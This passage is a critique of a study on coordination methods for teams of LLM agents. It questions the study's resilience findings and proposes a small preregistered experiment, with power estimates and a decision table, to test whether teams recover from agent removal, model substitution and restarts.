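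The pilot's four resilience figures have a correlation of 0.99 with ordinary quality. Four points are too few to prove much, but the figures may mostly reflect how good each team was to begin with. The coordinator team's score of 0.774 is also odd. Dochkina calls the coordinator a single point of failure, yet its team has the second-highest resilience, well above two methods without a coordinator. Perhaps the pilot never removed the coordinator, or removed it only after it had assigned the roles.

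### What the study does well

Dochkina documents her comparison of coordination methods much better than her shock test. The teams in each comparison had the same tasks and the same judge, and the sequential method outperformed the coordinator with three models, each tested on 120 tasks. She also applied three kinds of disturbance to one setup, which few researchers have done.

She acknowledges that AI judges rated all the work, that the judge changed between series, and that all the tasks were synthetic. She plans to have people evaluate 50 to 100 tasks. But none of her stated limits concerns the shock test, and her plans for future work do not include repeating it.

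Later work has not filled the gaps. Dochkina promises to publish the data, code and prompts once the paper is accepted, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no public release and no later version with the missing details. Lerer wrote a theoretical response arguing that the sequential method works because finished outputs create common knowledge among the agents. The abstract contains no mention of a new experiment or the shocks, so the response is not a replication.

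### The smallest test that would settle it

The easiest check needs no new runs, because Dochkina has kept her logs, including the judge's raw ratings. For each disturbance, she could publish the number of runs and the average quality on the task before it, the task it hit and the next task. These averages would show whether quality ever dropped. If it did not, only a new experiment can show whether a team recovers from a disturbance that lowers quality.

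The new experiment can use one team of 32 agents in a complete graph, coordinated by the Spectral Hierarchy because it has the highest index. The agents should run on GPT-4.1 mini if that model is still available. An experiment with a newer model would test whether the claim holds today, but a different result would not show that the original result was wrong.

The task must require work from every agent. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of programming teams, points out that when eight agents work on a task with four parts, four of them have no part. For this check, each agent could start with one of 32 source documents, and each task could require 32 findings. If each finding depends on four documents and each document is used in four findings, losing one agent's work puts four findings, or 12.5%, at risk. The documents should stay in an archive that any agent can open, so that another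 agent can take over the lost agent's work.

An ordinary program can compare the findings with known answers. If some findings need an AI judge, the judge should see the correct answer but not the agents' conversation. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) found that judges rated correct answers highly 97.5% of the time with the reference answer and 73.3% of the time without it. Showing judges the other agents' views changed their ratings of identical answers, in opposite directions for different judges.

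Each episode has three tasks that draw on the same documents. The disturbance comes halfway through the second task, much as Lee and colleagues interrupted agents while they were working, and the third task shows whether the team recovered within one iteration. Agents keep their histories and skill profiles throughout. Removed agents do not return, and new models stay in place.

The tester runs the first task once per episode, saves the team's state and continues from copies of it under five conditions:

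| Condition | Details |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | the baseline for the other four |
| Random removal | a newly drawn agent in each episode |
| Hub removal | the agent whose output the most colleagues used in the first task |
| Model substitution | eight newly drawn agents switch to a named model that does the job about as well |
| Restart | the same eight agents restart with their old model |

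The tester should first run about ten trial episodes. If a team that starts without one agent scores as well as the full team, the team still has more agents than the task requires, and the task needs changing. If losing the hub does no more damage than losing a random agent, the tester should give one agent a job that the others depend on, such as keeping the list of unfinished findings.

A team counts as recovered if the tester can be 95% confident that its average score on the third task is less than five percentage points below the baseline. The following figures assume that the difference between matched runs has a standard deviation of 12 points, which the tester can check using the trial episodes. With 60 episodes, a team that recovers fully has a 94% chance of passing for any one disturbance and at least an 83% chance of passing for all three. Sixty episodes are also enough to detect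 a fall of between four and five points on the second task.

The experiment takes 60 × (1 + 5 × 2) = 660 task runs, less than 3% of the number in Dochkina's study. If each agent uses 2,300 tokens per task, as in her sequential teams, the total is about 49 million tokens. The tester should record tokens and time for every run, in case the team recovers only by doing much more work.

| Second task | Third task | Conclusion |
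|---|---|---|
| clear drop | less than five points below the baseline | the team recovered within one iteration |
| no clear drop | less than five points below the baseline | the team absorbed the disturbance, so its recovery remains untested |
| any result | clearly more than five points below the baseline | the claim fails for this disturbance |
| any result | too uncertain to tell | more episodes are necessary |

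The tester should settle these rules, the choice of hub and the new model before seeing any results from the main test. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) is a useful example, because it repeats an earlier experiment from a written protocol with its decisions locked in advance. Priority shifts can wait for a separate test, since Dochkina reports no results for them. Repeating the experiment with the sequential method would take another 660 runs, but would be more useful to anyone who plans to follow her advice.
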